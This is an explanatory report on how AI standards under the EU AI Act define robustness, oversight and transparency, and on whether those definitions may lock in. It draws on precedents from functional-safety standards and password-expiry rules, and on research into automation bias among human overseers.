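# How AI standards define robustness, oversight and transparency, and whether the definitions lock in

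## How a definition in a standard becomes a test of compliance

A technical standard is a document in which experts agree how to make, test or describe something. Most standards are voluntary, but legislators rely on them because a law can require a product to be safe and leave the measurements to a standard. The European Union has long used standards this way for toys, lifts and medical devices. Its 2024 AI Act extends the method to software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. The Act classifies such uses as high-risk and sets technical requirements for them, including robustness, human oversight and transparency. European standards bodies are now writing the standards that specify these requirements in detail.

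Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, use many of the same words as the standards, often with different meanings. Such differences between professions are common and mostly harmless, but this one becomes a problem if the standard's meaning determines which safety work counts toward legal compliance and is then hard to change.

### The bodies that write AI standards

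Two committees do most of the standards work on AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly run SC 42. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC set up its counterpart, JTC 21, in June 2021. According to a Luxembourg data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), SC 42 had published 44 standards and was preparing 48 more as of July 2026, while JTC 21 had published 18 and was preparing 35.

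According to Gornet and Maxwell's *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024), experts join such committees through their national standards body, and their employers pay the membership fee. They come from companies, research institutes and public bodies, and industry is the largest group at ISO. The Vienna and Frankfurt agreements also allow the European bodies to adopt international texts whole. About 33% of CEN's publications come from ISO and 73% of CENELEC's from IEC, so a definition that SC 42 settles can enter a European standard with little further debate.

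The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, publishes voluntary frameworks, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American professional association, publishes its own standards. Their publications have no special legal standing in Europe by themselves, but Gornet and Maxwell expect them to influence European drafts by shaping what the market treats as good practice.

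### What a standard contains

prEN 18229-1, Part 1 of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, covers logging and has the usual layout of a standard ("prEN" marks a European standard still in draft). It opens with its scope and a list of normative references, which are other documents whose content forms part of its requirements. The terms and definitions come next, many with notes that explain or narrow them. The requirements follow, marked by the verb "shall". Annex ZA, at the back, sets out which clauses correspond to which parts of the AI Act.

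A standard has legal effect through its requirements. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the JRC, the European Commission's research service, notes that a document containing only guidance cannot give a company legal protection. A definition rarely contains "shall", the word that marks a requirement, so it takes effect through whichever requirement uses the defined term.

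In the logging draft, for example, the definition of "harm" affects how long a company must keep its logs. For each hazardous situation it has identified, the company must check whether the associated harm is irreversible. If so, it must keep its logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its source. To apply this clause, the company also needs the definitions section, which limits harm to injury, damage to health and interference with fundamental rights. A note adds that damage to property or the environment counts only when it can lead to one of those. So a system that could irreversibly destroy a warehouse full of goods, without endangering anyone's health or rights, does not trigger the longer retention period.

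### From the Act to the Official Journal

The logging draft also shows how a legal requirement becomes a standard. Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. For most of these systems, it specifies the purposes of the record but not which events to log. The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, rather than on the deployer, who uses it.

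The European Commission then requests standards from CEN and CENELEC. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten areas, including logging, human oversight, transparency and robustness, and requires the two bodies to cover every element of the matching article. A European standard written in response to such a request is a harmonised standard.

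JTC 21 drafts the text and sends it out for enquiry, the round in which national bodies comment and vote. The logging draft reached that stage on 28 May 2026, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027. Until then, its cover carries a warning that it is not a European Standard.

After a standard is published, the Commission checks it against the Act. If satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. This citation creates the presumption of conformity, which means that anyone who follows the standard is taken to meet the requirements it covers. Although drafters label the annex "informative", it determines how far the presumption extends, because it has to record any part of the law that the standard doesn't cover.

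The presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which must then disprove conformity, according to the European Commission's published answers on AI standards. A provider may ignore the standard, but must then show by other means that its system meets the Act. Gornet and Maxwell regard that freedom as largely theoretical, citing two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. They read *Fra.bo* (2012) as showing that harmonised standards can be mandatory in effect because every alternative costs more. *James Elliott* (2016) held that such standards form part of EU law.

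How much a provider loses by not following a harmonised standard depends on the product. Providers of hiring or credit-scoring tools assess their own systems either way, so for them the standard mainly makes compliance easier to defend. For AI built into regulated products, some product laws let the manufacturer skip external assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the Act as amended in 2026, it may do so only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. A manufacturer that used its own definition of robustness instead would then have to pay for an external assessment.

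### The timetable

Most of this legal effect has yet to occur. The one exception, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), is EN 18286, which covers the quality management systems of AI providers. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated a week later, the other standards were still in development, and the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

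The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the committee finalised a text of the risk management draft, prEN 18228, in December 2025 and submitted it to the Commission before any public enquiry. Germany's consultation, announced in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), opened about nine months later and ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026.

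The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk obligations, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, citing the late standards as one reason. The obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

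The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, three months before the logging standard is due to be published, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace the request.

### Copied and modified definitions

Drafters seldom write a definition from scratch. Most entries in the logging draft end with a source line, which is marked "modified" where the committee has changed the wording. Many of the changes are trivial. The entry for "life cycle" comes from a systems engineering standard, with "conception" changed to "inception". The entry for "AI system" comes from the Act, with "may" changed to "can", because in standards "may" expresses permission.

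The draft's change to the definition of "substantial modification" is less trivial. Under the Act, a change to a system after its release is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either alters the system's intended purpose or affects compliance with the Act's own high-risk requirements. The draft refers instead to "applicable regulatory requirements". Read literally, this wording could cover a change that breaches data protection law but does not affect compliance with the AI Act. The draft also has a clause on logging events that point to substantial modifications, so the new wording could alter what a provider has to record.

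The definition of "traceability" gained content as it passed from one standard to another. The committee took it from the quality management standard, where it means the "ability to trace the AI system and its history". CEN's logging draft keeps those words and adds a note, recorded in the source line as "modified – added Note 2". Under this note, traceability for the purposes of Article 12 means being able to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A provider might keep richer logs that can explain why a system gave a harmful answer while working exactly as intended. Other clauses, on hazardous situations, may call for such logs, but the extra detail does not count toward traceability as this note defines it.

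The European Commission foresaw some of this drift. Its request requires all the standards to use a common set of terms, and their definitions may not contradict the Act's. If a standard's definition differs from the Act's without contradicting it, the foreword and the annex must declare the difference and state that the Act's version prevails. These rules protect the meaning of "substantial modification", which the Act defines, but they do much less for robustness, human oversight and transparency, which are not in the Act's list of definitions. For undefined terms, the request forbids only meanings that contradict the legislators' intent or objectives. The committees therefore have the most freedom to define the terms they share with alignment researchers.

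Much of the shared vocabulary comes from one document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023), usually cited as ISO/IEC 22989:2022. It defines terms for subjects including machine learning, data and trustworthiness, and is intended for use in developing other standards. ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk, both use it as a normative reference. CEN and CENELEC adopted it unchanged in June 2023, and their members had until December of that year to withdraw conflicting national standards.

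The first edition of the main AI vocabulary dates from July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT. A draft amendment on generative AI, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), finished its enquiry in November 2025, and European publication is due in March 2027. The vocabulary will thus have lacked entries for generative AI, the most widely used AI technology of the period, for more than four years.

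International definitions do not always suit European law. ISO's risk management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in practice are usually those of the organisation using the standard. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A company could therefore manage risks to its own objectives very well and still neglect the risk of harm. The JRC brief warned of this difference, and the European Commission explains that it requested a separate quality management standard, which became EN 18286, because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the Act.

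### Why an outdated definition might survive

Economists have a theory of why inferior arrangements persist. The standard example, from David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), is the keyboard. Typists learned the layout that most offices had, and offices bought the layout that most typists knew, so the layout outlasted the mechanical typewriters that gave rise to it. The reference article *Path Dependence* lists David's three conditions for such an outcome and illustrates them with railway gauges. The parts of the system must fit together, as tracks and rolling stock do; each user must gain when others make the same choice; and the investment must be hard to reverse.

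W. Brian Arthur gave the idea a mathematical form in 1989, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Some buyers prefer technology A and others prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Every buyer also gains from earlier adopters of the same technology. A buyer who leans towards A gets a + r·n(A) from choosing it and b + r·n(B) from choosing B, where a is larger than b, n counts the earlier adopters and r is the value of each one. This buyer chooses B once B's lead, n(B) − n(A), exceeds (a − b)/r. The same holds in reverse for buyers who lean towards B. The lead changes at random until it crosses one of these thresholds, and from then on everyone chooses the same technology. The winner may not be the technology that would have served everybody better in the long run. As SFI Press notes in its commentary on the paper, Arthur's work means that the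 claim that markets choose the best technology holds only under certain conditions.

Standards plausibly meet David's conditions. The logging draft takes its definition of harm from the risk management draft and its definition of traceability from EN 18286. Because it copies the wording, a correction to either source doesn't reach the logging draft until another committee revises it. Auditors, software vendors and customers find it easier to work with one shared meaning. Test reports and staff training built around that meaning lose some of their value when it changes. According to the notes collected as *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, escape from lock-in is possible only if the present value of the gain from switching exceeds the cost.

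Some scholars doubt that lock-in matters much. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that the evidence for better keyboards than QWERTY was poor. Spulber, in *Unlocking Technology*, calls technology lock-in rare and points to the speed of innovation. That argument applies only partly to law. Innovation displaces an old product because somebody can sell a better one, but nobody can sell a rival to a definition cited in the Official Journal. However, a committee can decide to amend a definition, whereas no committee could change the keyboards people used.

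*Sorting Things Out* (1999), by Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, studies classifications in use, including the international list of diseases and a catalogue of nursing tasks. Supporters of the nursing catalogue wanted hospitals to see and count work that had never appeared in their records. Work tends to go unnoticed until it has a category, an effect the economists leave out. This suggests that definitions in AI standards can persist even without switching costs. If a conformity file has a section for stable output under noisy input but none for whether a model pursues the right goal, the file won't record work on goals, and few people will notice the gap.

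"Definitional lock-in" does not appear to be an established phrase. Writers on standards discuss lock-in more generally, for example in *Standards Development, Disruptive Innovation and the Nature of Participation* (Bagby, Mitra and Purao, 2006). The phrase is useful for a narrower situation, in which a definition written into a standard still determines what counts as compliant because changing it is costly, even though a better definition is available.

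1. Does the codified meaning differ from the research meaning?
2. Does compliance depend on the codified meaning?
3. Is the codified meaning costly to change?

The comparison of meanings has to include work that uses different terms, since researchers sometimes study the same thing under another name. Compliance depends on a definition only where a binding requirement uses the term and the law attaches a consequence to meeting that requirement. In December 2026, EN 18286 meets both conditions, while any answer about the European drafts is a forecast because their texts can still change. The difficulty of replacing a definition is the hardest of the three to judge, because a definition can be hard to replace and still be replaced. Europe developed a replacement when the definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the Act, and the process took more than three years from the first request to the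 citation of EN 18286.

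## An earlier case: functional safety standards and machine learning

The European AI standards are too new to show how long a standard's definition lasts after the technology has changed, so this section looks at the older standards for safety-critical electronics. Their committees settled the main rules for software in the 1990s, before neural networks were good enough to help drive a car, and are still revising them.

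Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on some system working correctly when needed. A fence around an industrial press protects people just by standing there, whereas a light barrier has to detect a hand and stop the press in time. The basic standard for such systems is IEC 61508, first published in 1998. Other committees have adapted it for machinery, process plants and cars.

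### How IEC 61508 grades software techniques

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by how much risk they must remove. For a function in continuous use, SIL 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 allows fewer than one per 100 million hours.

Nobody can demonstrate the highest level, SIL 4, by running the system and waiting to see whether it fails. If failures occur at random at a rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which drops to 5% when λT is about 3. To be 95% confident that λ is below 10⁻⁸ per hour, an engineer therefore needs 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years on a single device. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) gives the same number of hours for SIL 4.

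The standard therefore regulates how engineers develop the software. Part 3 lists techniques and grades each one for each SIL. These rows come from the table on software architecture in a draft by IEC (1997):

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault detection and diagnosis | no view | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| Safety bag (an independent monitor) | no view | recommended | recommended | recommended |
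| Artificial intelligence – fault correction | no view | not recommended | not recommended | not recommended |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | no view | not recommended | not recommended | not recommended |

The third row lists AI as "not recommended" at the higher levels, and engineers often cite it as advice against using AI there. The grade is weaker than a ban, because a developer may still use the technique after documenting the reasons and agreeing them with the assessor, who judges whether the system meets the standard. The second edition, which IEC (2010) published on 30 April 2010, kept these grades for AI. It was still the current edition when voting on its successor closed in November 2026.

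### Which kind of AI the entry covers

The entry concerns AI for "fault correction", which means repairing faults in a control system while the system is running. Part 7 of the standard explains that such AI can be very efficient because its rules "might be derived directly from the specifications" and checked against them. This description fits an expert system, which applies rules written by people, but not a neural network, which has no such rules. *AI at work* (2021) notes that the technique has a neutral grade even at SIL 1, despite Part 7's praise for it.

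Braband and Schäbe, who worked for Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, read the entry narrowly. A control system that rearranged itself after a fault would be unpredictable, which explains the poor grade. But a network that recognises obstacles performs the control function itself, so on this reading the entry doesn't apply to it, although the rest of the standard does.

Others have read it more broadly. An undated blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, summarises the entry as advice against any use of AI above SIL 1. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) treats repeated learning as a form of dynamic reconfiguration, the next row in the table, and concludes that machine learning cannot directly meet the existing standards. That objection is strong when a system keeps learning in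 use, but weak if the developer fixes the network's weights before release.

The narrow reading fits the text better, but a developer who relies on it has to persuade an assessor who may have learned the broad one. The entry's wording stayed the same for decades while most engineers came to mean something different by "artificial intelligence".

### Why neural networks fit ISO 26262 badly

ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, appeared in 2011, with a second edition in 2018. It uses its own scale, from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest level. Analog Devices found no mention of AI in the first edition, so in theory the advice in IEC 61508 applied to cars as well. The larger obstacle was the development process that ISO 26262 assumes.

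Under that process, engineers identify hazards, derive safety requirements from them and link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The process fails early for a neural network, because its developers choose training examples instead of writing out the behaviour they want. The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), gives the example of pedestrian detection. The goal "detect all pedestrians" is easy to state, but nobody can list all the ways a pedestrian might appear, such as in a wheelchair.

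The chain also breaks when developers change the system. In conventional software, engineers can usually add a protection against one hazard and check it separately. With a neural network, extra training data meant to address one hazard can change how the network responds to the others. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem with components that a supplier has already validated. Adapting such a model to a new task changes its weights, so the earlier validation no longer holds.

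ISO 26262 also recommends measuring how much of the code the tests exercise. Statement coverage counts the lines the tests run, and branch coverage counts the decision outcomes they reach. MC/DC, a stricter measure for ASIL D, requires tests to show that every condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself.

A toy network shows why these measures reveal so little about a trained model. It receives an object's height h and width w in metres and decides whether the object is a person:

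a = max(0, h − 1)

b = max(0, w − 0.5)

score = a − b

If the score is above zero, the output is "person". Suppose that training on standing adults and cardboard boxes produced these numbers.

| Object | h | w | a | b | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing adult | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | person (right) |
| Cardboard box | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | not a person (right) |
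| Wheelchair user, from the side | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | not a person (wrong) |

Testing the network on the adult and the box is enough for full coverage. Together, the two tests run every line, make a and b each take a zero and a positive value, and produce both outputs. Since each decision contains only one condition, the two tests also satisfy MC/DC. The network passes both tests but still fails to recognise the wheelchair user.

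With the last formula changed to score = a − 0.2b, the wheelchair user scores 0.18 and counts as a person, and the other two answers stay right. The correction changes one number and adds no code, so coverage is 100% before and after. In a hand-written program, a rule for wheelchair users would probably have its own branch, and the coverage report would show if no test had reached it. TR 5469 makes the general point that the structure of ordinary software roughly matches that of the problem, and that most models trained on data lack this match.

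### What engineers did in the meantime

Before the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 came out, Analog Devices remarked on its blog that AI already seemed widespread in new automotive technology. The writer wondered whether manufacturers were using it only for driver assistance, where the human driver remained responsible.

For more critical functions, a common solution is to surround the network with conventional software that monitors it. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes one such monitor, FAME. The engineers argue that if the network fails without warning, the monitor will detect the failure and put the system into a safe state. They don't claim that the network itself meets ISO 26262. The safety case depends instead on the monitor, which they can verify by ordinary means. IEC 61508 already recommended an independent monitor, which it called a "safety bag", from SIL 2 upwards.

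TR 5469 describes several versions. A simple back-up controller can take over when the monitor detects a problem, or a "safety cage" can keep the network's commands within fixed limits. The limits need careful design because, if they are too tight, the network adds nothing and the system behaves like the limiter.

A monitor works well when engineers can state simply what is unsafe, such as too much speed or too sharp a turn. Perception is harder to monitor because when a network misses a pedestrian, its output is the same as if the road were clear. To catch the mistake, the monitor must also recognise pedestrians, which may require a second network. Under TR 5469, developers may use one but should justify how independent the two networks are.

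Some engineers proposed changing the safety argument instead of the architecture. Braband and Schäbe suggested giving the AI a share of the failures its SIL permits and treating its errors as random, much like hardware failures. The assessor would then have to examine the model and the data in detail. As of 2020, the two knew of no complete published safety argument for any AI application. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes replacing the fixed tables with an assurance case, a structured argument that the chosen measures are enough for one particular system. A 2019 draft of UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, had already taken this approach, although Braband and Schäbe complained that it set out what to argue but not how.

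These workarounds kept development going. But according to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone*, the lack of rules for machine learning limited the safety designs available for mobile robots, which commonly depend on machine learning.

### The repair, document by document

The car industry's definition of safety initially had a gap. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error, but a neural network can miss a pedestrian when nothing is broken. ISO 21448 covers these "functional insufficiencies". ISO released a preliminary version in 2019 and the full standard, with an annex on machine learning, in 2022.

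TR 5469 followed on 8 January 2024, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The report sorts AI components into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I components, such as the software libraries that run a neural network, under the existing standards. Class II components need additional methods, and no methods are yet known that would reduce the risk of Class III components enough. Deep-learning models usually belong to Class II or III. The report also grades uses of AI and permits learning during operation only where the AI cannot affect the safety function. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements.

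In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It includes a clause on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems (ISO, 2024). *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to software that estimates a battery's charge. The paper explains that the specification adds AI requirements to the ISO 26262 process and works alongside ISO 21448 where complex sensors are involved.

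The work to fix the standards for cars is still incomplete. In September 2026, the Chinese state outlet China.org.cn reported that Chinese and American experts would lead work on a further international standard because the existing ones offer only general principles (王, 2026, *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*). The new standard would set numerical targets, starting from at most one failure per 10,000 hours of operation and dividing that allowance among the AI components.

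IEC 61508 has taken longer. According to TR 5469, the entry on AI for fault correction is under review. The functional safety committee and SC 42, the international AI committee, are jointly writing a series called ISO/IEC TS 22440, according to BSI, the British standards body. Part 1 will set requirements on the subject of TR 5469. DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, lists three situations Part 1 will cover: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project on 6 May 2024. According to ISO/IEC, the comment period on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. Portail Qualité still listed the whole series as under development in July.

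National committees voted on a draft third edition of IEC 61508-3 between 21 February and 16 May 2025, according to the cover of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025). The final vote closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

IEC (2026) lists a clarification of how the standard applies to AI among the changes to Part 1. The draft of Part 1 in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* adopts the classes from TR 5469. It covers Class I, and Class II in combination with TS 22440. If that wording stays, the new edition could be published before TS 22440, on which it depends. None of the changes that IEC lists for Part 3 concerns the old AI entry.

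### Forced password changes

Password rules became outdated in a simpler way, when researchers tested one and found that it worked badly. A 1985 US Defense Department guideline gave the reasoning for regular password changes as a formula, P = L × R / S, where P is an attacker's chance of success, L is the password's lifetime, R is the rate at which the attacker can guess, and S is the number of possible passwords. Halving the lifetime therefore halves the attacker's chance of success, assuming that each new password is a fresh random choice.

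*The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) examined about 7,700 defunct accounts at a university that had required a password change every three months. Many users had only changed a digit or moved a symbol. An attacker who knew an earlier password could guess a later one in fewer than five attempts for 17% of the accounts. With a stolen password file to test guesses against, the attacker could succeed for 41%, within about three seconds per account.

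In June 2017, the US standards agency NIST reversed its advice on password changes. Under its guideline SP 800-63B, organisations "should not" require users to change passwords periodically, only after evidence of a breach. The 2025 edition made this recommendation a requirement by replacing "should not" with "shall not".

Other rulebooks were slower to change. NIST's own catalogue of security controls for federal agencies, SP 800-53, kept its specific requirement for a maximum password lifetime until September 2020, so two NIST documents conflicted for three years. The payment card industry's standard required a password change every 90 days in a version that remained valid until March 2024. Its 2022 version still requires this where a password is the only safeguard, unless the company continuously analyses the security of each account.

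### How far the two precedents apply to AI terms

The length of each delay depends on the starting date. For machine learning, a reasonable starting date is 2012, when a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. For passwords, it is the date of the 2010 study.

| Outdated rule | First official correction | Later correction |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic password changes | 2017, after 7 years | 2025, after 15 years |
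| Car safety rules without machine learning | 2022, after 10 years | 2024, after 12 years |
| IEC 61508's treatment of AI | 2024, after 12 years | third edition, after at least 14 years |

Only part of the delay in functional safety counts as definitional lock-in, which requires that a better meaning already exist. In 2012 nobody knew how to show that a neural network was safe enough for ASIL D, and in 2024 TR 5469 still offered no method for Class III components. The committees were partly waiting for research. The password rule is a clearer case because organisations could have replaced it immediately by no longer forcing password changes. NIST still took seven years to change the rule, and updating the rulebooks that had copied it took longer.

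The definitions of the AI terms may take longer to fix. The old safety standards made it harder for carmakers to sell products they wanted to build, and mandatory password changes annoyed almost everyone who had to make them, so the people burdened by these outdated rules had a motive to get rid of them. But a definition of robustness that left out whether a model pursues the right goal would make compliance cheaper, so providers would have little reason to complain.

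The workarounds may not transfer either. An engineer can add a monitor to a neural network because a car or a press usually has a safe state, such as standing still. Software that ranks job applicants has no obvious equivalent. Stopping it prevents further rankings but does nothing for an applicant it has already wrongly rejected.

AI standards also differ from IEC 61508 in their legal status. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) notes that IEC 61508 was not a harmonised standard under any EU product directive, yet companies followed it worldwide. Harmonised standards under the AI Act carry a presumption of conformity, which gives companies an additional reason to keep to the standards' definitions of AI terms. However, the Commission can request a revision or adopt its own specifications if a standard falls short, a power that no public authority held over IEC 61508.

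## Human oversight in the AI Act and scalable oversight in research

The AI Act does not define human oversight, but Article 14 requires that people be able to monitor a high-risk system while it is in use and intervene when something goes wrong. This requirement rests on the assumption that a competent person with suitable tools can tell a bad output from a good one. Because that is sometimes false, alignment researchers study scalable oversight, which means supervising AI whose work people cannot fully check unaided.

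### Article 14, duty by duty

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people ("natural persons") can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whether the system is used as intended or misused in foreseeable ways. It matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

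The measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, software that decides benefit claims might hold every refusal of a large claim until a caseworker releases it. The provider might instead instruct the benefits office to reread one refusal in twenty.

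The provider must also enable the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand what the system can and cannot do well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies, to remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), and to interpret the output correctly. Under the same qualifier, the provider must enable them to decide, in any particular case, not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 14 also requires a stop function, which the next section covers.

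An example in a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), shows how much a human overseer has to do. A smart insulin pump misreads a patient's blood because of a physical fault and proposes the wrong dose. No doctor checks the dose, and the patient injects it. A doctor on duty could prevent this only by knowing that the dose depends on a sensor that can fail, doubting a number that may look plausible, and correcting the dose before the injection.

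The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

Deployers have their own duties under Article 26. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise, according to *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German engineering association VDE.

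Outside biometrics, Article 14 doesn't specify how many errors an overseer must catch or what share of outputs a person must check. Earlier policy papers had considered stronger measures. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, trace the article back to the Commission's 2020 White Paper. Its options included requiring a person to validate an output before it took effect, and letting the output take effect immediately but remain open to human review. Article 14 permits both approaches but doesn't require either.

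The duty on automation bias is similarly weak, because the provider only has to help people stay aware of the bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that cause it. They question whether the Act should have regulated the bias directly, and they want harmonised standards to refer to the research on it.

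The strongest word in the article, "effectively", is hard to test. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), an authority can use a checklist, which is cheap but may approve an arrangement that doesn't work, or run an experiment with real overseers, which costs far more and depends heavily on the context.

### The draft standard on human oversight

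The scope of the European draft meant to settle such details has changed several times. In February 2026 VDE still described human oversight as part of EN 18229-1, along with logging and transparency. By March CEN had moved it to a Part 3 on transparency and human oversight, and by the end of May that part covered only human oversight. Germany's standards body published the draft, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October.

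The European Parliament reported that the draft was still under development two weeks later, but it may now move quickly. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional procedure that allows late AI standards to skip the formal vote if the draft passes its enquiry. When a draft skips the vote, the committee addresses the comments in the next version, which it starts preparing as soon as the first is published. The August wording could therefore become the first standard with few changes.

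According to the table of contents of CEN's draft, the provider identifies risk scenarios and a "reaction timeframe", presumably the time a person has to act before harm occurs. The draft divides oversight measures into three categories, which the following table applies to an office that uses AI to decide benefit claims.

| Category in the draft | Possible measure in a benefits office |
|---|---|
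| Retrospective review | A caseworker rereads a sample of last week's refusals |
| Alert-triggered intervention | The software holds files with contradictory income data until a caseworker has read them |
| Continuous monitoring | A supervisor watches the refusal rate and suspends the system if it jumps |

The choice of category should depend largely on the time available. Reviewing refusals a week later may be acceptable for a benefit that the office can pay in arrears but would be useless for an insulin dose.

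A separate clause covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Software that protects a power grid, for example, may have to act within milliseconds, before an operator could read an alert. The committee thereby accepts that a system can comply even when nobody can stop an individual action in time. The requirements that replace intervention will matter a great deal, because providers often choose how fast their systems act and could use "infeasible" as an easy excuse.

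Other clauses concern the overseer's workload. They require the provider to consider overload and conflict, and they limit the residual risk that can remain when the deployer carries out the measures. These limits would make it harder for a provider to sell a poor system with an instruction to check everything.

The draft has one clause about awareness of automation bias and another about testing, so it seems to go further than Article 14. The obvious test is to plant errors. For example, reviewers working alone might find 80 of 100 wrong decisions, but only 50 when the system recommends those decisions. The recommendations would have led them to miss 30 more errors. AESIA's guide also lists "forced error" among its measures for keeping overseers alert. If the final standard requires such a test, providers will need evidence of how people behave with their system, and a warning in the manual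 won't be enough.

The draft treats disregard, override and reverse as separate functions. In the benefits office, a caseworker who disregards a recommendation decides the claim as if the software had made no recommendation. Overriding replaces the software's refusal with an approval, and reversing undoes a refusal that has already taken effect. Reversing is the most technically demanding because the office also has to find and correct every consequence of the original decision, such as a notice sent to the housing department.

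The international committee is writing its own document, ISO/IEC 42105, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), which went to a twelve-week ballot on 24 November 2025. It defines human oversight as human control and monitoring of AI systems and applies throughout the life cycle, so it can include supervision during development, whereas Article 14 is limited to the period of use. The international text is only guidance, so it cannot create a presumption of conformity. A company that follows it closely could have good oversight and still have to show separately that it meets Article 14.

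### How well people catch AI errors

Radiologists provide a clear test of automation bias, because they are experts who judge images for a living. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 of them to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists classified correctly:

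| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group, which had only five members, misjudged more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. All of them would have met any reasonable requirement for competence and training.

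The experiment probably overstates how well real overseers catch errors, because it contained many wrong suggestions. Errors in a well-made product are rare, and people are bad at finding rare things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Overseers may therefore miss a larger share of an AI system's errors as the system becomes more accurate.

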